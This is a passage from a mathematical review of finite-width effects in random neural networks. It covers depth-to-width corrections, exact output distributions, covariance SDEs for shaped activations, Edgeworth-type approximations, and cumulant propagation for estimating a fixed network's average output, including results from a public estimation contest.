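Suppose now that the weights are independent again, with a fresh matrix in each layer, but follow a non-Gaussian distribution symmetric around zero. As in the count of colliding ReLU paths, terms in which every weight occurs exactly twice depend only on the variance, and terms in which a weight occurs more often are smaller by at least one factor of n. This explains why most of Dyer and Gur-Ari's fitted exponents barely changed when the weights were plus or minus one.

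The corrections are larger when the weight matrices are sparse. Suppose each weight is kept with probability $p$ and divided by $\sqrt p$, and is otherwise set to zero. The variance is unchanged, but the fourth moment is larger by a factor of $1/p$. Corrections of order $1/n$ become corrections of order $1/(np)$, where $np$ is the average number of connections into a neuron. At width 1,000 with 1 per cent of the weights kept, each neuron has about ten inputs, so the corrections are of order 1/10. Muça Cirone and colleagues allow $p$ to shrink as the network grows, provided $np$ goes to infinity.

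### A graph language for polynomial activations

To pair weights that lie inside activation functions, their proofs use graphs with a vector at each vertex and a matrix at each edge. A graph's value is the sum, over one neuron index per vertex, of the product of all the corresponding entries. A chain of edges represents a product of matrices. Branches that meet at a vertex represent entry-by-entry multiplication, which a power inside an activation function requires.

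As in Aitken and Gur-Ari's proof, the output becomes a finite sum of trees. With $\sigma(z)=z^2$ and one hidden layer, there is a single tree, in which one edge for the output weight leads down to a vertex and two edges for first-layer weights lead from there to the input. For a general polynomial, each layer contributes one term for each power $z^m$, in which $m$ smaller trees meet at a vertex. Each tree's coefficient is a product of derivatives of $\sigma$ at zero, divided by a factor that corrects for identical branches.

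The activation functions now appear only in the coefficients, so Wick's theorem applies to every tree. Pairing two weights glues their edges together, as it does when the linear network's diagrams are drawn with indices as nodes, and each remaining vertex gives a factor of n. Every pairing leaves the same number of edges, so by Euler's formula the number of vertices is largest when the glued graph is a tree.

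Each output tree contains a single output weight, which has no partner within the tree, so the tree cannot be glued to itself. The leading terms in a product of outputs glue the trees together in pairs, and the sum over these pairings is Wick's formula, which gives the Gaussian limit. The tangent kernel joins two trees where their derivatives match. Unlike a single output tree, the result can be glued to itself, so the kernel has a nonzero mean. Its mean squared deviation from the infinite-width kernel is of order 1/n at fixed depth, or 1/(np) with sparse weights.

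Muça Cirone and colleagues state these results for any symmetric weight distribution with finite moments and a fixed number of inputs, but the first layer, unlike later ones, needs a further condition. Its preactivations are sums over the inputs, and they become Gaussian only if the first-layer weights are Gaussian or the input is spread over many coordinates. For example, with one input x = 1, first-layer weights of ±1 and $\sigma(z)=z^2$, every hidden neuron outputs exactly 1, so the network's output has variance 1, but the kernel formula gives 3.

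Their result on gradient spectra assumes as many inputs as neurons. Let J be the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer's activations, and let $m_k^{(L)}$ be the average k-th power of the eigenvalues of $JJ^{\top}$ as n grows at fixed depth L. Earlier work had found only the first two of these moments. The gluing argument gives all of them:

$$m_k^{(L)}=\sum_{\pi}\;\prod_{B\in\pi}\mu^{(L)}_{|B|}\prod_{B'\in\pi^*}m^{(L-1)}_{|B'|},\qquad \mu^{(\ell)}_k=C_W^k\big\langle\sigma'^{2k}\big\rangle_{K_\ell},\qquad m_k^{(0)}=1.$$

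The sum runs over the divisions π of k points on a circle into blocks whose polygons do not cross. The complement π* groups the arcs between neighbouring points, with two arcs in the same group if a line can join them without crossing a polygon. Divisions with crossings disappear at large n because they would leave a closed loop in the glued graph, which makes their terms smaller by a power of n.

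For k = 2 there are two divisions, and the recursion is $m_2^{(L)}=\mu_2\,(m_1^{(L-1)})^2+\mu_1^2\,m_2^{(L-1)}$. For a linear network $m_2^{(L)}=L+1$, so the eigenvalues have mean 1 and variance L. For ReLU at $C_W=2$, $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=2$, which gives a variance of 2L. The theorem covers only polynomials, but the paper presents numerical evidence that it also holds for ReLU. The variance measures the spread of eigenvalues within a single infinitely wide network, so it depends on L and not on L/n. In a linear orthogonal network all eigenvalues equal 1, so the variance is zero.

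The proofs omit biases, which would only complicate the bookkeeping. Extending them to non-polynomial activations is harder. Muça Cirone and colleagues propose approximating these activations by polynomials, but this would have to be done before averaging, because the sum over pairings can diverge, as it does for GELU.

### Where the L/n law comes from

In linear and ReLU networks, the L/n law comes from independent random factors, one per layer, that multiply the squared length of the signal. At leading order, the law does not depend on the weights being Gaussian. Each factor's variance depends on the independence of entries within a matrix and on the activation. For ReLU, independent entries account for 2 of the 5 in 5L/n and the activation for the other 3, so the law still holds for orthogonal weights, with a smaller coefficient. In a linear network the matrix is the only source of noise,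 so orthogonal weights remove the law completely. In tanh networks the noise from the activation fades with depth.

Drawing a new matrix at each step makes the factors independent. If the same Gaussian matrix is reused at every step, the factors are correlated, the mean drifts, and the relevant scale falls from $n$ to $\sqrt n$. A reused orthogonal matrix preserves length at every step of a linear recurrence, so the drift requires both the reuse and the random stretching that independent entries produce.

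## Networks whose depth grows with their width

Each layer of a random ReLU network multiplies the shared variance S by an independent random factor. Truncating the 1/n series at first order replaces this product with a sum, which is accurate only while the total correction is small. The fourth moment at one input has an exact formula, so we can check how quickly the approximation fails.

### How deep is too deep for one correction

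With Gaussian weights and $C_W=2$, the output's fourth moment is $3K^2$ times $(1+5/n)^L$. The first-order expansion replaces this factor by $1+5L/n$. At width 100 the values are:

| Hidden layers | Exact | First order | $e^{5L/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 131 | 6 | 148 |

The binomial theorem identifies the missing terms:

$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L=\sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom Lk\Big(\frac5n\Big)^k .$$

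The k = 1 term sums the excess from collisions in one layer at a time. The k = 2 term does the same for every pair of layers. There are about $L^2/2$ pairs, so this term is about $(5L/n)^2/2$. At 100 layers of width 100, the largest terms are k = 4 and k = 5, each about 24, while the first-order result keeps only the k = 0 and k = 1 terms, which are 1 and 5. Getting within 10 per cent of the exact value requires every term up to $1/n^8$.

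The binomial coefficient is a polynomial in L with leading term $L^k/k!$. Keeping only this term at each order gives the series of $e^{5L/n}$, which recovers nearly everything the first-order result omits. The exponential is 13 per cent too large at L = n = 100 and 1.3 per cent too large at L = n = 1,000. As the network grows at a fixed ratio L/n, the exponential becomes exact, while the first-order result stays wrong by about the same factor.

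The width must be roughly ten times the depth for the first-order fourth moment to be within 10 per cent of the exact one, and about 35 times the depth for it to be within 1 per cent. The first-order formula is less accurate for higher moments. With ten layers of width 100, the exact eighth moment is 16.8 times its Gaussian value, while the first-order formula gives 4 times.

### Exact output distributions at one input

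Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* derives the output density at a single input without a series expansion. The result holds for linear and ReLU networks of any width and depth, assuming Gaussian weights and no biases.

For a linear network with one hidden layer of n neurons, the output is distributed like a sum of n/2 independent Laplace variables, whose densities fall exponentially on both sides of zero. With two hidden neurons, the output $v_1u_1+v_2u_2$ is a single Laplace variable. Its fourth moment is 6 times its squared variance, which matches the result from counting pairings. As n grows, the sum approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The output distributions of deeper linear networks require the Meijer G-functions mentioned earlier.

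Because independent coin flips decide which neurons are on, a ReLU network is a mixture of narrower linear networks, one for each possible number of active neurons in each layer. With one hidden layer of two neurons there are three cases:

- With probability 1/4 no neuron is on, and the output is exactly zero.
- With probability 1/2 one neuron is on, and the output is a product of two Gaussian variables with variance K.
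- With probability 1/4 both neurons are on, and the output is a Laplace variable with variance 2K.

The fourth moments of the last two cases are $9K^2$ and $24K^2$, so the mixture has fourth moment $4.5K^2+6K^2=10.5K^2$. The formula $3K^2(1+5/n)$ gives the same value at $n=2$. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* independently derives an equivalent density.

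These distributions have heavier tails than any truncated series can produce. The output is built from products of L+1 Gaussian weights, and a product is most likely to reach a large size ρ when each factor reaches about $\rho^{1/(L+1)}$. The probability of an output beyond ρ therefore falls roughly like $\exp(-c\,\rho^{2/(L+1)})$ for some constant c, more slowly than the Gaussian $\exp(-c\,\rho^2)$. A series in 1/n cut off at any order gives a Gaussian density times a polynomial, so its tails are always thin. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan call the heavy tails an essentially non-perturbative effect.

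The difference is already large in moderately deep networks. With ten ReLU layers of width 100, the Gaussian approximation puts the output more than five standard deviations from zero in about 6 of every 10 million draws. The first-order correction raises this to 2 in 100,000. By the log-normal law for S, the true figure is about 5 in 10,000. (The first-order density that Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan give for ReLU has a coefficient of 5/4 where the fourth moment requires 5/8.)

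### Depth proportional to width

Hanin and Nica point out that the order in which depth and width grow matters. If the width goes to infinity first, S does not fluctuate at any depth, whereas the typical S shrinks to zero if the depth does. Growing the depth L and width n together, with L/n fixed, gives a limit between these extremes.

*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* lets the depth grow like $\gamma n^{\beta}$ and finds three outcomes for the moments of the output, scaled to variance one:

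- For β < 1 they tend to the Gaussian values, so a network can become arbitrarily deep and still be Gaussian if its width grows faster.
- For β = 1 the moment of order 2k tends to $(2k-1)!!\,\exp\big[\tfrac52\gamma k(k-1)\big]$. These are the moments of a Gaussian variable multiplied by the square root of an independent log-normal one.
- For β > 1 all moments beyond the variance go to infinity, although the typical output goes to zero.

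In the middle case, the moments determine neither the distribution of S nor that of the output. Because the output is Gaussian once S is fixed, Hanin and Nica's separate theorem on the distribution of S also gives the distribution of the output. In the paper's own test, with width 100, up to 50 layers and 10,000 sampled networks, the output distribution followed the mixture closely while moving steadily away from the Gaussian.

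### Two inputs and a stochastic differential equation

Hanin and Nica did not determine the joint distribution at several inputs. In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li, Nica and Roy (2022) found it for networks with nearly linear activation functions.

They treat the layer number as time, with t = ℓ/n, so that a network of depth L ends at time T = L/n. At one input, each ReLU layer multiplies S by one plus a random term of variance 5/n. Over n layers these terms add up to an effect of order one, and in the limit S follows

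$$dS=\sqrt5\,S\,dB .$$

Here B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time dt is Gaussian with variance dt. Such an equation is called a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Its solution at time T follows the log-normal law.

An ordinary ReLU network has no such equation for two inputs. Each layer changes the correlation between the two signals by an order-one amount. If time is measured in units of n layers, the correlation jumps to one immediately and stays there, so every input produces the same output up to scale.

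Li and colleagues avoid the jump by shaping the activation function, which means making it more nearly linear as the network grows. Earlier experimental work had found that shaping speeds up the training of deep networks without normalisation layers. The shaped ReLU has slope $s_+=1+c_+/\sqrt n$ for positive inputs and $s_-=1+c_-/\sqrt n$ for negative ones. At infinite width, a layer with these slopes raises a correlation ρ by

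$$\frac{(s_+-s_-)^2}{s_+^2+s_-^2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

For ReLU the first fraction is 1. For the shaped version it is about $(c_+-c_-)^2/(2n)$, so the correlation changes by an order-one amount over about $n$ layers. If the slopes approach 1 more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the correlation still jumps to one, and if they approach it faster, the network behaves like a linear one.

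With this scaling the correlation follows

$$d\rho=\Big[\nu(\rho)-\tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2)\Big]dt+(1-\rho^2)\,dB,\qquad \nu(\rho)=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\Big).$$

Only ν depends on the activation function; it comes from the function's kink and increases the correlation. The other two terms are present even in a linear network, and the infinite-width theory omits both.

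Li and colleagues tested the equation on 8,192 networks of width 150 and depth 150, with $c_+=0$, $c_-=-1$ and an initial correlation of 0.3. Infinite-width theory keeps only ν and predicts a final correlation of 0.38 for every network. A rough integration of the full equation gives a median of about 0.5, with a third of networks outside the range from −0.3 to 0.9. The sampled correlations closely matched the distribution the equation predicts. In ordinary ReLU networks of the same size, correlations reached one faster than the infinite-width recursion predicts. Random fluctuations push some correlations close to one, where they stay because the noise nearly vanishes.

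For more inputs, the whole covariance matrix V of the signals obeys an SDE. The noise in its entries has covariance

$$V_{\alpha\gamma}V_{\beta\delta}+V_{\alpha\delta}V_{\beta\gamma}$$

between entries αβ and γδ, which are two of the three pairings of Wick's theorem. This noise couples all the inputs, so the joint distribution of the outputs does not follow from the distributions for each pair. At one input the variance of the noise is $2V^2$, as in a linear network. Shaping therefore replaces the 5 in the exponent by 2, and at L = n the fourth moment is about 7 times its Gaussian value instead of 148 times.

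### Shaping a smooth activation

For a smooth function φ with φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = 1, Li and colleagues use $s\,\varphi(x/s)$ with $s=a\sqrt n$. At one input the variance V then follows

$$dV=\frac{\kappa}{a^2}\,V(V-1)\,dt+\sqrt2\,V\,dB,\qquad \kappa=\tfrac34\varphi''(0)^2+\varphi'''(0).$$

V can become infinite at a finite t, meaning a depth proportional to the width, if κ is positive but not if κ is zero or negative.

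For tanh, κ = −2 and the drift pulls V back towards 1. With a = 1, the equation has a steady state in which V is exponentially distributed with mean 1/2. The output of a network much deeper than it is wide then has a Laplace distribution. The ratio of its fourth moment to its squared variance stops growing with depth, whereas a first-order series would predict that it grows without limit.

The shifted softplus $\ln(1+e^{x+x_0})$, rescaled to satisfy the two conditions, has $\kappa=(\tfrac74-e^{x_0})/(1+e^{x_0})^2$, so it is stable if $x_0$ is at least ln(7/4) ≈ 0.56. Li and colleagues have 5/4 instead of 7/4, although the derivatives they list add up to 7/4. They conclude that the shift of about 0.41 chosen in earlier experiments is stable, but it is below the corrected threshold and therefore unstable.

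### Para-Gaussian approximations

When L/n is small, a corrected Gaussian density is easier to use than an SDE and does not require shaping. Nica and Ortmann call theirs para-Gaussian. For one output at one input, it is the density from the layer recursion, a Gaussian times a fourth-degree polynomial. For several inputs and neurons, the correction is a sum of fourth-order Hermite polynomials (fourth derivatives of the Gaussian density divided by the density itself), with the covariances between entries of the matrix S as coefficients.

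The main theorem bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At fixed depth, the distance to the true joint distribution is of order $1/n$ for the plain Gaussian and $1/n^2$ for the para-Gaussian.

The proof interpolates between the two distributions. Write S as its mean plus a deviation Δ, and let g(t) be the Gaussian probability of some event when the covariance is the mean plus tΔ. Then g(0) is the Gaussian approximation, and the average of g(1) over draws is the true probability. Now expand g(1) in a Taylor series around t = 0 and average each term:

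- The first derivative averages to zero, because Δ does.
- The second derivative involves products of two entries of Δ, which are of order 1/n, and gives exactly the Hermite term.
- The third derivative involves third moments of Δ, which are of order $1/n^2$, and so is the remainder.

The theorem makes the same mild assumption about the activation function as Hanin's bound on cumulants, and ReLU, tanh and GELU all meet it. It also requires the infinite-width kernel to be strictly positive definite on the chosen inputs in every layer, even for smooth activation functions.

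Celli (2026) proved a more general bound some months earlier in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*. Keeping the first 2m−1 moments of the deviation of S gives an error of order $n^{-m}$, and no better rate is possible if the expansion is centred on the mean covariance. The hidden weights need not be Gaussian, as long as the output weights are. The same rate holds for Bayesian prediction with the expansion in place of the exact prior.

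Adding more terms does not always improve the fit at a given width. In Celli's example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, adding an eighth-order Hermite term made the fit worse at small widths and better only at very large ones. The worse fit may be partly due to the coefficient of that term, which is at least twice the value computed from the moments of S.

A para-Gaussian density can also become negative. For a ReLU network of width 100, this happens after 18 layers, about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, if the density uses the exact fourth moment.

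### How the approximation fares with several inputs

Nica and Ortmann compute the coefficients with the first-order recursion from layer to layer. For linear networks they also solve for the covariances of S exactly, which shows what the recursion leaves out. At two perpendicular inputs, each with kernel K, the covariance between the two variances in S is

$$\frac{K^2}{3}\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^L+2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^L-3\Big].$$

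The recursion to first order in $1/n$ gives zero covariance. The paths connect the two inputs only if their pairing changes at one layer and changes back at another, so the leading term is $L(L-1)K^2/n^2$. With 32 layers of width 32, the full covariance is $1.56K^2$. At equal depth and width, an unusually large output at one input therefore makes a large output at a perpendicular one considerably more likely.

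Simulations of linear networks at width 32 agreed with the exact solution. The recursion's predictions were accurate when the ratio of depth to width, L/n, was small, but too low once depth was comparable to width. ReLU networks of width 64 with up to 32 layers showed the same pattern. There is no exact ReLU formula for two different inputs, so simulations are the only check in that case. For a four-layer linear network, the para-Gaussian approximation to the joint density of the outputs at two inputs matched the samples closely near the centre and was least accurate in the tails.

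### What is still uncontrolled

The para-Gaussian theorem and Celli's bounds assume a fixed depth, and neither paper works out how their constants depend on it. The ReLU formula suggests an error of order $(L/n)^2$, but this is not a proven bound. Celli notes that recent estimates for Gaussian weights could in principle cover depth and width growing together, but leaves this to future work.

With several inputs, Celli's constant grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix shrinks. In a critical ReLU network, the signals from two inputs align with depth, so this eigenvalue falls like $1/\ell^2$. The guarantee therefore weakens in deep networks even when $L/n$ is small, though the approximation itself may not get worse.

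For smooth activations at fixed L/n, the SDE applies only to shaped networks. When κ is positive, convergence holds only until V reaches a fixed bound.

An ordinary tanh network at criticality may not need shaping. Its signal shrinks with depth, so after about n layers the preactivations are of order $1/\sqrt n$ and tanh is nearly linear. Treating the layers as continuous time suggests that $x=nS$ follows $dx=-2x^2\,dt+\sqrt2\,x\,dB$. The relative variance of x at small t is 2t/3, which matches the first-order result $2L/(3n)$. This argument is heuristic and covers only one input.

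Li and colleagues also found no straightforward way to condition their SDE on training data, so it describes networks before training but does not yet give predictions for trained networks.

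## Estimating the average output of one given random network

The averages so far have all been over the weights, with the inputs fixed. Given one particular network, we may instead want its average output over many inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) keep the weights fixed and average over inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Physicists call this a quenched average, and an average over the weights an annealed one.

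The networks are fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Every layer, including input and output, has n neurons, and every weight has variance 2/n. The usual way to estimate the average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N inputs, runs the network on each and averages the results. Its squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. Wu and colleagues instead compute an estimate from the weights, without running the network on any input.

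### Two different averages

The average over weights is no help here, because it is zero at every input. A single network usually has a nonzero average. With one hidden layer, a neuron with incoming weights $w_j$ has a Gaussian preactivation of standard deviation $|w_j|$, and the mean of a ReLU of such a variable is $|w_j|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The average output is therefore exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j v_j\,|w_j|,$$

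where $v_j$ are the output weights. For two hidden neurons with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 0.5) and outgoing weights 0.5 and −0.3, this gives (0.5 − 0.39)/2.51 ≈ 0.044.

The square of a network's average output over inputs equals the average of $f(x)f(x')$ over two independent inputs. Averaging over the weights as well gives the kernel averaged over pairs of independent inputs, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimension. For perpendicular inputs and four hidden layers, the infinite-width recursion gives an output correlation of 0.68, so about 68 per cent of an output's mean square comes from the network's average and 32 per cent from variation between inputs. The kernel gives the typical size of the average, but the actual average in one network depends on that network's weights.

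### Why width still helps

Fix the weights of a wide network and let the input vary. Each preactivation is a sum of n terms, none of which dominates, so for most draws of the weights it is nearly Gaussian over the inputs. Two different neurons are also nearly uncorrelated. In the first layer their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[z_i,z_k]=\sum_{j=1}^n W_{ij}W_{kj}.$$

For fixed weights, the covariance between two neurons' preactivations is a sum of n products with random signs, each of typical size 2/n, so its typical size is $2/\sqrt n$. Each preactivation has variance about 2, so the correlation between the two neurons has typical magnitude about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.06 at width 256. Averaged over the weights, the correlation is exactly zero.

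The higher cumulants are smaller still. A joint cumulant of $r$ preactivations is typically of order $n^{(1-r)/2}$, which is $1/n$ for three preactivations. The exceptions are cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as $\kappa[z_i,z_i,z_k,z_k]$. Their terms contain squared weights, which cannot cancel, so they are of order $n^{(2-r)/2}$, as in the average over weights.

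Low-order cumulants therefore describe a layer's distribution well, and *cumulant propagation* updates them layer by layer from the input to the output. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the method in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. Wu and colleagues worked out which quantities it must track to beat sampling.

### One layer, step by step

The user picks a maximum order K. The input has mean zero, the identity matrix as its covariance and no higher cumulants. Passing through a weight matrix is simple, because cumulants are linear in each argument. With $a_j$ for the activations below,

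$$\kappa[z_{i_1},\dots,z_{i_r}]=\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_r}W_{i_1j_1}\cdots W_{i_rj_r}\;\kappa[a_{j_1},\dots,a_{j_r}].$$

Multiplying in one weight matrix at a time takes about $n^{r+1}$ operations.

The activation function needs more work. Let Y be a Gaussian variable with the mean m and variance s² of neuron i's preactivation. The Hermite coefficients of σ at that neuron are

$$h_k(i)=\frac{1}{s^k}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\Big(\frac{Y-m}{s}\Big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^{(k)}(Y)\big].$$

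Here $\mathrm{He}_k$ is the k-th Hermite polynomial ($u$, $u^2-1$, $u^3-3u$ and so on), and $\sigma^{(k)}$ is the k-th derivative of $\sigma$. The first expression is also defined for functions with a kink. For a neuron with that mean and variance, $h_0$ is the activation function's average value and $h_1$ is its average slope. For ReLU with m = 0 and s = 1, $h_0$ to $h_4$ are 0.40, 0.5, 0.40, 0 and −0.40.

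If the preactivations are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of two activations is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\sigma(z_i),\sigma(z_j)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,h_k(i)\,h_k(j)\,\mathrm{Cov}[z_i,z_j]^k .$$

Wick's theorem gives the k-th term. Each neuron supplies k factors, which can be paired with the other neuron's in k! ways. With unit variances and a correlation of 1/16, the first term for ReLU is 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so keeping only the first term gives an error of 2 per cent, which shrinks as the width grows.

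For cumulants of any order and preactivations that are not Gaussian, Wu and colleagues prove a sum over diagrams:

- Draw one circle for each activation in the cumulant, and put $k_v$ points in circle v. The circle contributes $h_{k_v}/k_v!$.
- Divide all the points into blocks. Each block contributes the joint cumulant of the preactivations its points stand for.
- Keep only the diagrams in which the blocks connect all the circles. Leave out any diagram with a block of one or two points inside a single circle.

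The last rule prevents double counting, because the Hermite coefficients already include each neuron's mean and variance. It also makes truncation possible. A Taylor series of σ around zero produces infinitely many diagrams of the same order in n, since adding means and variances to a diagram does not change its power of n. The Hermite coefficients sum all of these diagrams at once.

With a single circle, the sum gives the mean activation:

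$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]=h_0+\frac{h_3}{6}\,\kappa[z,z,z]+\frac{h_4}{24}\,\kappa[z,z,z,z]+\dots$$

The $h_4$ term is the correction $\tfrac{V}{8}\langle h''''\rangle$ in the layer recursion, where the fourth cumulant is $3V$. The $h_3$ term has no counterpart in the recursion because odd cumulants vanish in the average over weights.

### Repeated indices and two repairs

The truncated series fails when a neuron appears twice. Setting i = j in the covariance formula replaces the small covariance with a variance of order one, so the later terms no longer shrink as the width grows. For ReLU with unit variance, the first term gives 0.25, while the true variance of the activation is 0.34. The first term is therefore more than a quarter too low at every width.

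Wu and colleagues avoid it by rewriting every cumulant with a repeated neuron in terms of powers of its activation, so that all the indices are distinct. For example,

$$\kappa[a_i,a_i,a_j]=\mathrm{Cov}[a_i^2,a_j]-2\,\mathbb{E}[a_i]\,\mathrm{Cov}[a_i,a_j].$$

The diagram sum then uses the Hermite coefficients of σ² as well as those of σ. The quantities on the right are called power cumulants. The variance of one activation becomes $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]-\mathbb{E}[a_i]^2$, which takes two one-dimensional integrals to compute.

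The other repair applies when K is odd. Cumulants of order K+1 whose neurons appear in pairs are as large as some that the algorithm tracks, so leaving them out would make the estimate inaccurate. Their main effect on the next layer depends only on their sum, which the algorithm carries as one extra number. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the activations' variances. Without the two repairs, the squared error in the experiments stayed of order one however wide the network was.

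With both repairs, the method for K = 2 works as follows. Each weight matrix W changes the mean vector μ to Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ to $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. At each activation, a neuron's new mean is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(Y)]$ and its new variance is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(Y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(Y)]^2$. The covariance between two different neurons is multiplied by the product of their coefficients $h_1$. For ReLU, $h_1$ is the probability that the neuron is on. The estimate is the mean vector after the last weight matrix.

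### Accuracy and cost

At order K, the squared error is of order $1/n^K$. For K = 1, the algorithm ignores the covariances between activations. Together, these contribute a random amount of order $1/\sqrt n$ to the variance of a preactivation in the next layer, which shifts the mean activation by the same order and gives a squared error of order $1/n$. For K = 2, the first quantities left out are third and fourth cumulants of order $1/n$, so the squared error is of order $1/n^2$.

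The basic algorithm takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. A factorised version saves a factor of n from K = 3 on. If the preactivations are Gaussian with covariances $C_{ij}$, the largest diagrams for three different neurons give

$$\kappa[a_i,a_j,a_k]\approx h_2(i)h_1(j)h_1(k)\,C_{ij}C_{ik}+\text{two similar terms}.$$

An array of n³ numbers can be built from an n-by-n matrix, so multiplying by the weight matrix W takes n³ operations instead of n⁴. Each activation layer adds new terms of this kind, which all later layers must also process, so the total number of operations grows like L² instead of L, where L is the number of layers.

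| K | Squared error | Basic algorithm | Factorised | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/n$ | $n^2$ | $n^2$ | $n^3$ |
| 2 | $1/n^2$ | $n^3$ | $n^3$ | $n^4$ |
| 3 | $1/n^3$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n^5$ |
| 4 | $1/n^4$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^6$ |

The theorems give weaker guarantees than the table suggests, because they cover every tolerance ε² and K has to be a whole number. For a squared error slightly below 1/n, K = 1 is not accurate enough and K = 2 takes time of order $n^3$, the same as sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which matches sampling. The factorised algorithm takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster than sampling by a factor of n, provided ε² is at most of order $1/n^2$.

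Both theorems hold for fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and tolerances no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. Their mean squared error is averaged over random weights, and the proof computes it with Wick's theorem, pairing the weights one layer at a time. The older method therefore shows that an algorithm for one network works on typical networks. Wu and colleagues expect the theorems to extend to general activation functions, but they do not analyse the truncated terms for that case.

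### A recurrent network with fixed connections

*Solution of a large nonlinear recurrent neural network at fixed connectivity* (Wakhloo, 2026), a paper in theoretical neuroscience, derives a result with the same structure. It considers N neurons with a fixed random connection matrix J and averages over random external input. The correlation between two different neurons is again of order $1/\sqrt N$. To leading order, the average of a product over distinct neurons is a sum over pairings of these correlations, as in Wick's theorem. When a neuron appears more than once, its factors must stay together in one single-neuron average, for the same reason that Wu and colleagues need power cumulants. The diagrams expand around the limit in which the neurons are independent, and Wakhloo sums them to prove a formula for the correlations that Shen and Hu conjectured in 2025. The response of one neuron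 to a push on another involves the matrix $(I-RJ)^{-1}$, where R is the response of a single neuron. The expansion $I+RJ+R^2J^2+\dots$ of this matrix is a sum over all paths from one neuron to the other along the actual connections. Wakhloo's formulas give only the leading order in $1/\sqrt N$, whereas cumulant propagation becomes more accurate with each increase of K.

### Tests against sampling

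Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They computed the reference values from $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs per network and averaged the errors over five networks. They measured compute in arithmetic operations instead of time.

At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers the factorised versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10. The error followed $1/n^K$ closely at large widths, and results for GELU and tanh were similar. (The tanh networks had biases, because without them the average output is zero by symmetry.)

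The method does worse than sampling in narrow networks, where raising K can increase the error. It also does worse with eight hidden layers of width 256 once K reaches 4. Its advantage is smaller, and often disappears, when the comparison uses running time on a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues attribute this to slow or repeated operations in their code, and have not yet tested an optimised version.

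### The cost of depth

The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth, unlike the error of sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, divided by the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where the constant depends only on $K$. Their evidence is a heuristic argument and measurements at width 256, in which the error grew roughly like $L^K$. The depth-to-width ratio therefore limits this method too, even though the weights are fixed.

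A public contest has since tested deeper networks. Alignment Research Center, whose researchers wrote the paper, invited entrants to improve the algorithms by any method in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). AIcrowd, the contest's host, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best entries at width 256 and depth 32, where L/n is 1/8, were mostly variants of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of contestants' write-ups, reports that tracking only the first two moments of each layer gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Higher orders did not close the gap, because the gain from the K = 3 algorithm fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. One contestant found that an error in the estimated means passes from layer to layer almost undiminished, so the errors of all 32 layers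 accumulate.

For the next phase, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and depth 16, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Under the conjecture, the bound for K = 3 is 512 times smaller for these networks. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) describes an entry built on the factorised K = 3 algorithm. The published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so the entry compresses the terms from earlier layers. It also adds an approximate fourth cumulant. Its squared error was about $2.1\times10^{-8}$, compared with $3.9\times10^{-6}$ for K = 2. Pure sampling did about 200 times worse on the contest's score, which multiplies the error by the share of the permitted computation used.

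### Rare events

Sampling works worst for rare events. If an event has a probability far below 1/N, N samples will probably contain no example of it, and if one does appear, the estimate will be far too high. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 if the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability.

On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the factorised algorithm with K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about 2 in a million. It remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

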